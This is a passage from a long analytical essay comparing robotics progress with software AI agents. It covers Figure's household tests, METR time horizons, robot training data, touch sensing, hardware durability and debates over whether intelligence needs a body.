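The clearest advance has been in the home. In September, the Californian company Figure tested Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoid, in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. The robot had to gather toys, fold towels and make beds. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that it completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%). An otherwise identical model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed about 9%.

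Figure ran the test itself, but Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules. The company fixed the scoring in advance and used one version of the model per task in every home. It gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention as a failure. To pass the living-room test, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each toy. A robot with a 96% chance of success on each of fourteen toys would clear the room only about 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴), so a robot can score low on whole tasks while doing fairly well on their parts. Figure's 56% combines three different tasks, so we can't use it to calculate the robot's real success rate per toy.

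Rivière and Denain had named transfer as the main bottleneck and found that companies seldom demonstrated it, so Figure's test in thirty unfamiliar homes is much better evidence than a polished video. Figure also released about four hours of videos. In one, the robot missed the last object, changed its angle and picked it up. It cleared a living room in about a minute and a half, with a person handing it the basket, but needed more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

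Skills have also begun to transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence taught its π0.7 model to fold clothes on small, hobby-grade arms, and the model then folded them on two large industrial arms, though its training included no folding demonstrations on those arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The demonstration covered only one skill and one new pair of arms. Since October, customers have been able to upload their own data, adapt the company's models to a particular job and run them on their own robots, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). A customer who has to supply data for the job isn't yet buying a robot that can do it on arrival.

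The newer evidence from industry is mostly about how long robots can keep working. Figure's conveyor-belt demonstration in the February assessment lasted an hour. Infobae reports that Helix 02, the predecessor of Helix 2.5, has since run a logistics operation by itself for 200 hours, although it relied on data from its workplace. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, an older Figure robot spent ten months of 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for the pilot.

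A paying customer is better evidence of a robot's usefulness than a video, because someone outside the company has judged the work worth the price. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage crates) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). But payment doesn't show how much a robot does by itself. 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, NEO, which will arrive with only basic autonomy. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder jobs.

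Better language models have not removed the need for specialised control software. Anthropic tested language models both steering robot arms directly and supervising a vision-language-action policy, a program trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The models did far better with the policy, but their supervision usually made the policy perform worse than it did alone. The best recent models recovered most of that loss, and the strongest ones improved results on tasks the policy couldn't do by itself.

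### How long a task can software finish?

Researchers commonly measure software agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on a computer, by their time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, whereas Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people.

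To find a model's horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. On METR's original software tasks β was about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

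In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR applied the method to other fields, using published benchmark scores. Horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. In one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused three-quarters of the failures, so precision was a problem even on a screen.

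Tesla's self-driving software, the only physical system for which METR reported a trend, improved much more slowly than software agents. METR's measure for Tesla, which it calculated by a different method, doubled about every 20 months, a growth rate of about 50% a year. METR still found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

Progress in software agents has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) that the time horizons METR measures on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed those tasks because it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its older set.

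Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a warehouse. If β is still 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. The last number is rough, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Still, the gap between eight minutes and 27 hours makes it misleading to compare software's 27-hour horizon with a robot that has to pick goods correctly 99 times in 100.

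The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

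A bigger doubt is whether tidy test tasks resemble ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on jobs that its own researchers gave to agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was nearer three hours than 27. Success also varied with the job, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Tasks that call for judgement are harder still. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable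 Tasks* (2026).

Naam is right that 27 hours overstates how much of a working day agents can take over. But agents at OpenAI doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, so the improvement extends beyond benchmarks.

### Why nobody has a time horizon for robots

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that a robot test, unlike a programming test, needs either hardware or large-scale simulation, and that someone has to put everything back after each physical attempt.

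RoboArena, a community-run service, ranks robot control programs through a tournament. Volunteers compare two programs at a time, and the results feed into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this approach because it needs fewer expensive trials. But a rating shows only which program tends to beat which, and the top one might still fail in most kitchens. Some teams that signed up as assessors have also left many of their assigned comparisons unfinished.

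Company tests give actual success rates, but each company chooses its own tasks and pass mark. Robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, according to a figure from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported in April in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). In September, a robot from the company Figure had a 44% failure rate, but Figure chose three chores and trained the robot for each of them, so the two rates don't show that failures halved in five months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that software agents fail roughly one attempt in three, but on wholly different work, so subtracting that rate from either robot rate wouldn't measure the gap between robots and agents.

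Even if robots were easy to test, the time a task takes a person might be the wrong measure of its difficulty. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR found that this barely held for questions about videos, where models did almost as well on long clips as on short ones. In robotics the order is sometimes reversed. Turning a key takes a person a couple of seconds but is very hard for robots, which already do the longer job of carrying meals across town for paying customers. METR has no good data on how well human time predicts difficulty for robots. It listed task-by-task results from RLBench, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, among the data it still wanted to collect.

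Running a robot for a long time doesn't show that it can do a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, DYNA's robot, which folded napkins for a day, did a task of about a minute 850 times.

Estimates of how many years robots are behind software therefore depend mostly on the assumed rate of progress. Suppose, despite these objections, that one of Figure's chores takes a person two minutes. The robot succeeds about half the time, so two minutes would be its horizon. Software's 27 hours is 810 times as long, or nearly ten doublings. If robots improved as fast as software does now, they would reach 27 hours in about three years. At the pace METR measured for Tesla's cars, they would take about sixteen. If the target is instead the three hours from OpenAI's internal work, the two estimates fall to about two years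 and eleven years.

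## What holds robots back: data, touch and durable hardware

Robots could improve as quickly as software agents or much more slowly, like Tesla's cars, depending on what is holding them back. Companies can ease a shortage of training data fairly directly by paying people to record more. But if a robot's finger wears out in a month, someone has to find a better material, rebuild the finger and wait to see whether it lasts.

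### Robot experience has to be made

The text that language models learn from already existed. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that Epoch AI estimated the stock of good, accessible text at about 300 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. A model can practise predicting each word in a passage from the words before it, so one passage provides many exercises and contains the right answers. A robot has to learn which movement to make next, so its examples must pair what the cameras saw with what the motors did, and somebody has to record them.

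Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a leading model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset Goldberg knew of covered about one year.

Datasets have grown considerably since that comparison. The startup Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of physical interaction, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). Maniformer, a Shanghai company, has used wearable devices to record over a million hours of people at work, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*. The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks is far smaller, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can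 think of to get more data*. The table converts all these figures to years, at 8,766 hours per year.

| Collection | Hours | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a leading model | 880 million | 100,000 | Goldberg |
| All of YouTube | 310 million | 35,000 | Goldberg |
| Maniformer's recordings of people | 1 million | 114 | City News Service |
| Training data for GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | Remix Reality |
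| Largest teleoperated dataset, August 2025 | 8,800 | 1 | Goldberg |
| Largest open robot dataset, 2026 | 3,500 | 0.4 | Understanding AI |

By these figures, a leading language model has about 1,750 times as much data as GEN-1, a much smaller gap than 100,000 to one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that GEN-1's predecessor, GEN-0, had 270,000 hours of data. Generalist AI released GEN-0 only five months before GEN-1. Closing the gap would take eleven or so more doublings, which at that pace would take about five years. The last doubling alone would require more than 400 million new hours.

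Peng Pai, a co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, says in Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026) that nobody can yet confirm or refute targets for how much data robots need, such as a million hours. Such targets, Peng says, often come from converting language-model token counts. What the data contains also matters. In Peng's example, driving 100 kilometres along an empty road may teach a model almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction may show that the vehicle's camera and laser sensor give conflicting readings of what is an obstacle.

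Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that a seven-year-old can open an unfamiliar drawer after at most seven years of experience in one body. GEN-1 had eight times as many hours. Even allowing for what evolution built into the child, this gap leaves a lot of room for better learning methods.

### Four ways to get more data

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while its camera images and joint positions are recorded to train a model to imitate the movements. The data suit the robot perfectly because they come from it. But Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. Each hour also ties up both a robot and a person. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction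 of the recordings seem to be useful for training.

Filming people is cheaper because it needs no robot. In May the startup Shift offered to clean any New York flat for free so that it could film the work with cameras under the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings. But ordinary video does not record depth, and Goldberg doubts that software will recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. Cameras on the worker's head and sensors on the hands help, but somebody has to label and convert the footage. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's estimate of 100 yuan to capture an hour of footage and another 500 to 700 to prepare it. At those prices, Maniformer's eventual goal of 100 million hours would cost 60 to 80 billion yuan, or around $10 billion. That sum is large but not absurd, since it is close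 to the total reported in Lichtenberg's *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (2026).

A simulated robot can fall over millions of times without breaking anything. Figure's humanoid learned to walk in simulation, and Understanding AI reports that the company fit years of practice into a few hours. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the outcome depends on friction and on tiny deformations where surfaces meet. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

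A robot learning by trial and error also rarely succeeds by chance at a task such as hammering a nail. In a 2017 experiment, a virtual robot needed 50 hours to learn hammering, even when researchers rewarded it for partial progress. Starting with 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and hammered better. More recently, the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling across 94,200 virtual scenes, and a real robot trained on this data could do jobs such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left out cloth, rope, food and tight insertions because existing simulators model them too poorly.

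Robots could also learn on the job. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Davison reports in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that Karl Pertsch, a robot-learning researcher, expects data to become much cheaper once useful work pays for collecting it. But a robot has to be fairly good before anyone will use it, and it needs data to become good. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, with explicit geometry and physics, to make robots reliable at one narrow job, and then extending them to neighbouring jobs. That should work for warehouses, but it could be a slow route to plumbing, because a robot learns little about pipes from handling parcels.

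### Do robots improve predictably with more data?

A scaling law is a simple formula that describes how performance changes as data, computation or model size grows. Scaling laws let companies estimate the benefit of a larger language model before building it, which encouraged them to spend heavily on these models.

Evidence for similar laws in robotics is now fairly strong. *Physical AI* cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robots generally improved in this regular way, and faster than models improve on language tasks, though controlled studies remain rare. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted a curve to the errors of small models that predict the results of a robot's movements. The curve then forecast the errors of two larger models not used in the fitting.

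Results on real robots matter more than prediction error on a computer, which isn't the same as success with real objects. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. With more video, the models made smaller errors in predicting human movements, and the decline fit a curve almost perfectly. Real robots completed more of their tasks as these errors fell. EconoTimes points out that the robots still needed matched human and robot demonstrations. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success rose steadily on three types of robot as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

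Predictable progress can be slow, however. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that success on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of human video to 80.0% with 10,000 hours, following the formula

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

The two figures imply that b is about 4.4, so each tenfold increase in video adds about 4.4 percentage points. Reaching 99% by adding video alone would take roughly 200 million hours. The formula can't be trusted that far out, and gains were larger in unfamiliar conditions, but the estimate shows why few companies rely on volume alone.

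In earlier experiments described in *The Curse of Precision* (2026), demonstrations in new rooms and with new objects helped robots far more than extra demonstrations in the same setting. Practice on the target task also helps. After its broad training, GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data per task and succeeds up to 99% of the time on some tasks. Generalist AI acknowledges that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some jobs need better than 99%, according to The Robot Report. The known scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment or extra computation during a single attempt, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes, so they offer little guidance about robots that learn on the job.

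### Brooks's argument about touch

More data will not help if they leave out something essential. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argued that video leaves out touch. Brooks spent decades building robots at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

Robot companies hope to repeat the success of neural networks that transcribe speech, label pictures and write prose. Brooks argues that those networks succeeded only after people had found good ways to capture sound, images and text. Telephone engineers, for instance, had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back to someone else. Figure and Tesla were teaching humanoids from video of people's hands, so Brooks thinks they were collecting the wrong data, however much of it they had.

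To show how much touch contributes, he describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

The table compares the human hand with several robot hands. The strength figures and robot sensor counts come from Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*.

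| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Touch sensors | About 17,000, with 1,000 at each fingertip | 17 on one hand, 94 on one from Unitree |
| Weight one hand can lift | About 20 kg for an average man | 9 kg for NASA's Robonaut 2, 4 kg for the Shadow hand |
| Reaction to a slipping object | Grip tightens in about 74 milliseconds | Many control programs commit to 0.5–2 seconds of movement at a time |

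The strength gap has narrowed since then. Boston Dynamics' new four-fingered hand for its Atlas humanoid is stronger on average than a human hand and has a dense array of pressure sensors, according to Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026).

Sensing remains the harder problem. Zhang and Deng find that no existing sensor matches skin in detail, speed and force measurement at once. A gel pad with a small camera behind it can resolve finer detail than skin, but it usually takes only 30 to 60 readings a second. A piezoelectric film, which produces a voltage when strained, measures vibrations thousands of times a second but doesn't register steady pressure. Different sensors also produce different kinds of signal, so laboratories can't easily pool their recordings. One of the touch datasets that Huxiu mentions holds about 3,000 hours.

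### How much can a simple gripper do?

Most working robots don't have human-like hands. Two parallel fingers that open and close have been the standard design since the 1960s, and suction cups handle many parcels. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, Goldberg discusses why such grippers often outperform human-like hands. Amazon's Vulcan shows how useful a specialised arm can be, and Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key without touch sensors.

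Mechanical design can replace some sensing. A robot can push a peg into a hole without locating the hole exactly if its wrist contains springs in the right arrangement. When the peg meets the hole's sloping rim, the springs let the wrist shift, and the contact forces guide the peg in without any computation.

Other sensors might also substitute for skin. Driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for lacking human eyes, and a robot could combine pressure readings with infrared or ultrasound. When a reader suggested something similar, Brooks replied that he did not object to such solutions and was criticizing learning from ordinary cameras alone. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that workers constantly perform tasks such as reaching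 into a bag and picking out the right object by feel.

A more troubling objection for Brooks is that language models also lacked a sense that experts thought essential, yet they learned to discuss the world without seeing or touching it. Brooks says he had not expected this. One important difference is that text contains what a language model has to produce, whereas a video of a hand holding an egg doesn't record how hard the fingers press. At best, a model could guess the pressure from the way objects bend and slip.

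In an experiment that Zhang and Deng describe, researchers left a robot's camera-based control program unchanged and added a small network that used touch readings to correct its movements. After 40 to 80 minutes of practice, success on tasks involving a lot of contact rose from between 5% and 40% to between 85% and 100%. Touch clearly mattered, as Brooks says, but the robot didn't need 17,000 receptors or a vast library of recorded touch, at least to learn one task at a time. Brooks therefore has a strong argument that video alone won't produce human dexterity, but a weaker one that robots will be unable to do most manual work for a long time.

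### Bodies that last

Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Boston Dynamics' Alberto Rodriguez calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an IEEE Spectrum passage reproduced in Dave Lee's *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (2026). Fitting all the parts into a human-sized hand tends to make the hand fragile, expensive or both. Touch sensors make this worse, because the soft material that makes them sensitive wears out long before the electronics underneath.

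Small electric motors produce a lot of heat and little force for their weight. Engineers therefore add gears, which multiply the force but can break when a robot's hand hits something. Boston Dynamics designed the joints of the new Atlas hand to give way on impact, and left out the little finger so that the hand would have fewer motors and fewer parts that could fail. Britain's research agency ARIA is paying for more radical replacements, including artificial muscles and electronic skins. A simulation can suggest designs for these, but someone still has to use the material for a month to see how well it lasts.

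Walking robots can also fall. When one starts to topple, its motors add energy to restore its balance, and if it falls anyway, its legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so an adult-sized robot may be dangerous even if a child-sized one seems harmless. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. A commenter on his article who appears to speak for Agility Robotics replied that factories can fence off such robots for now, and that the company had a 24-month plan to make them safe around people. Wheels are a simpler remedy. Huxiu's discussion includes the judgement that a wheeled base with a lifting column could handle more than 95% of current tasks.

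Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss the cost of robots in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Suppose a robot costs $40,000 and lasts 20,000 working hours, so that its purchase price comes to $2 an hour. If a joint fails every 100 hours and each repair costs $1,000, repairs add $10 an hour. If the robot also works at a third of a person's speed, it costs $36 to do what a person does in an hour. Halving the purchase price would save $3 of that, while making the joints last ten times as long would save $27.

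Lee gives a real example, Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. They already worked well six years before the discussion, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can think of no major hardware breakthrough they needed, and he suspects that maintenance, engineering for reliability and thin profits slowed their spread. Humanoids also have to compete with cheaper machines bolted to the floor, which can often do 90% of a task if a person brings them the parts.

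### Brains or bodies?

Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks humanoids are not very useful today mainly because of the software that controls them, and she believes the same was true of driverless cars. Lee puts more weight on the humanoids' bodies. He doubts that current robot hands can match human ones, and he thinks energy use, reliability and repair would hold robots back even if the hands were good.

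Figure's household test supports Cotra, because better training alone made the same robot far more successful. Atlas's new hand also supports Cotra, because it can change a drill bit when a person controls it remotely. But Figure's chores were gentle, and neither demonstration shows how well a robot would work after a year of hard use. Starship's slow spread supports Lee, though it could equally reflect a small market for lunch delivery.

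The two obstacles partly overlap, since good software can make up for a poor robot hand. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps if machines had bigger knobs. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories are making. She would expect slower progress if general-purpose robot software stagnated. Most of this evidence would shift both their views in the same direction.

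A better test of their disagreement would change one part of the robot at a time. Cotra is right about the main obstacle if robots that customers already own can do new jobs after each software update and keep doing them for thousands of hours. Lee is right if the updated robots get near-perfect scores in short trials but keep needing repairs, or if the same software does far more work with a better robot hand.

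## Whether advanced AI would bring capable robots, and whether it needs a body first

Cotra and Lee disagree about how far better software alone could take robots. Two stronger claims each imply that capable robots would lag advanced AI only briefly, if at all. The first is that a mind has to learn from a body, so AI cannot master all remote work until robots are fairly capable. The second is that an AI that has mastered all remote work could also run robots, so capable robots would soon follow. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

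### The case for a body

In the 1960s Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that engineers would automate "a flexible central nervous system" long before they automated equally flexible senses, hands or legs. The two technologies have since advanced in that order. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the prediction in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and asked whether the work of the nervous system might depend on the body it controls. Logical, detached thinking might grow out of perceiving and moving and still need their guidance, in which case nobody could automate it first.

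Dreyfus's main example was recognition. A person who reaches for water and sips milk by mistake tastes neither at first, because the taste makes sense only against what the person expected. Dreyfus argued that such expectations belong to a body that acts in the world, and that a computer following explicit rules could not have them. He applied this to speech, writing that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that took dictation from any speaker and that further progress was unlikely.

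Computers now transcribe speech well without bodies. Dreyfus was criticising programs with hand-written rules, and a defender could fairly say that neural networks, which learn from examples, are closer to his own picture of perception. That argument supports much of his criticism of 1960s AI, but not his claim that recognising speech requires a body.

Rodney Brooks turned the thesis into an engineering programme at MIT. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), he called it the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. A designer who accepts this must connect the system to sensors and actuators, so that it draws all its knowledge from the sensors and expresses all its goals as physical action. Brooks's first such robot, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, so it moved away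 when anyone approached. He then added a layer of control that made it wander, and another that made it head for distant places.

Brooks supported the hypothesis with the history of life. Fish appeared about 550 million years ago, people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded that language and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". Moravec used the same history to argue that movement is harder to automate than reasoning. Brooks used it to make a stronger claim, that engineers cannot build reasoning *without* movement. The order in which animals acquired their abilities doesn't establish this, because engineers can start from a library of text, which no animal could.

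Brooks considered the reply that evolution may have sped up because it had arrived at symbols, so engineers could skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He answered that robots reasoning with symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was fair evidence about robots, but it had little bearing on machines that prove theorems.

Other researchers objected at the time. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that creatures can do a startling amount without reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what they can do without concepts. Oren Etzioni's 1993 reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which to study complete agents, partly because experiments there cost little. Software agents now work in those environments and learn from the results of their actions. An AI may well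 benefit from acting in an environment, but it doesn't follow that it needs a physical body.

### Learning the physical world by watching

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs the startup AMI Labs, holds the best-known recent version of the thesis. He thinks human-like intelligence requires a model of the world learned from images, video, sound and other sensory data, but not necessarily a body. He also thinks systems trained mainly on text won't lead to human-like intelligence.

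A world model, in the definition he gave in April, takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts what the world will be like afterwards:

next state = f(current state, action)

A machine with a good f can plan. Before it moves, it can predict that pushing a glass to the left will make it fall off the table, then evaluate a different push. LeCun told the same audience that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of World Labs, similarly describes world models and "spatial intelligence" as the next frontier, according to *From language models to world models* by CNIL, the French data-protection authority.

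LeCun's evidence is mostly about what robots and cars can't do. He said in a talk in October that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet no car can drive itself everywhere, and no robot can do the tasks a 10-year-old does without training. He concluded that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world does not (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026).

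He also compares language models with small children, as in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. By a rough calculation, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, they have sent about 115 trillion bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains. Successive glimpses of a bedroom wall are almost identical, and children born blind learn to reason without any visual data.

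Whether LeCun is right matters for AI risk. Sexton (2025) argues in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that if general intelligence requires embodied AI, runaway self-improvement cannot begin until robots match people's spatial understanding and motor skills. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), LeCun rejected warnings about losing control of AI from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September, partly because he thinks language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

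### How far AI got without a body

AI systems without bodies have reached or come near expert level, which we wouldn't expect if reasoning depended on having a body. Claude did much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking ability.

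LeCun accepts that language models do well at coding and mathematics, which he attributes to such sequences being more predictable than the real world. That is hard to reconcile with a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. Narayanan's explanation, fast and accurate feedback, fits better, and it also shows why a world model might matter more for robots than for software agents. A software agent can run a program without predicting the result and restore the previous version if it crashes, but a robot can't restore a glass it has broken, so it has to predict what its actions will do.

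The test is imperfect because today's leading models learn from pictures as well as text. But the pictures seem to have contributed little to their reasoning, at least early on. The philosopher David Chalmers notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also took images scored about the same on standard exams. Text also conveys other people's sensory experience. The success of language models is therefore evidence that a particular AI doesn't need a body of its own, but not that intelligence could have arisen in a world where nobody had ever had one. Even Brooks now writes that these models succeeded with "none of the long expected grounding" in experience of the world.

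In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) reaches a similar result by argument. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses, bodily sensations or mental images. It could still judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Ruling this out would require showing that all thought depends on the senses or the body, but the research Chalmers reviews supports only the claim that some thought does. If the pure thinker could also read and write, it could learn about water or Barack Obama from what people say about them.

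A thinker without senses could use the word "red" correctly but wouldn't fully grasp the colour, and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers argues only that language models' lack of senses is no reason to deny that they think. The lag in robotics doesn't depend on whether they do. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, someone who believed it had done so without thinking would still have to accept the proof.

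The argument still holds for physical skill, because an AI needs data from acting or watching before it can handle objects well. But training on text helps even here. Chalmers cites experiments in which models trained only on text arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern as models that had also seen images. In other experiments he cites, brief training adapted a text model's representations to control a body. Engineers already build many robot control programs by starting with a model trained on text and pictures and adding a component that outputs movements. A system of this kind guided a humanoid around an unfamiliar kitchen in September, so "completely helpless" is too strong a description.

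This weaker claim could still shorten the lag. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering, involve predicting how objects bend, slip and break. If AI can learn to predict this only from a lot of robot experience, it will master the last remote jobs late, around the time robots become capable. So LeCun has a reason to expect a short lag even though he thinks human-level AI is a long way off.

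### Binder's argument from remote work to robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also starts from the physical content of remote jobs. He asks what an AI that had mastered them could do next. His argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. Remote work includes jobs as varied as mechanical engineering and animation. Doing all of it takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning.
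2. Anything with those abilities can operate machinery, if it has actuators to work with.
3. Existing kinds of machine can do skilled physical work under a competent operator, as decades of teleoperation have shown.
4. An AI that can do every remote job could therefore do skilled physical work through robots.
5. Once an AI can take the operator's place, general-purpose machines become worth building in large numbers.

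People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and also to build structures under water and perform surgery. Binder also argues that such machines stayed rare because they still need an operator and so save no labour, which made them worth buying only where a person couldn't be physically present. If he is right, the lack of general-purpose machines today is weak evidence that they are hard to build, because nobody had much reason to build them.

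Those examples show that a machine under remote control can be precise, but they are a selected group that covers a narrow range of jobs. A surgical robot carries instruments made for the operation, and staff stand by to change them. Manipulators in a nuclear facility work slowly among objects that engineers arranged for them. The piloted robots that make beds in San Francisco homes are closer to what a general-purpose robot would have to do, and they are much newer.

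#### What a pilot can't feel

Brooks quotes Holson, who set robots the fifteen household challenges, on the limits of the equipment people use to teach robots by remote control. The operator gets no force feedback from the robot's wrists, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and has no sense of touch. Judging from videos, Holson guessed that precision was about one to three centimetres, which is good enough for handling towels but far too coarse for threading a needle.

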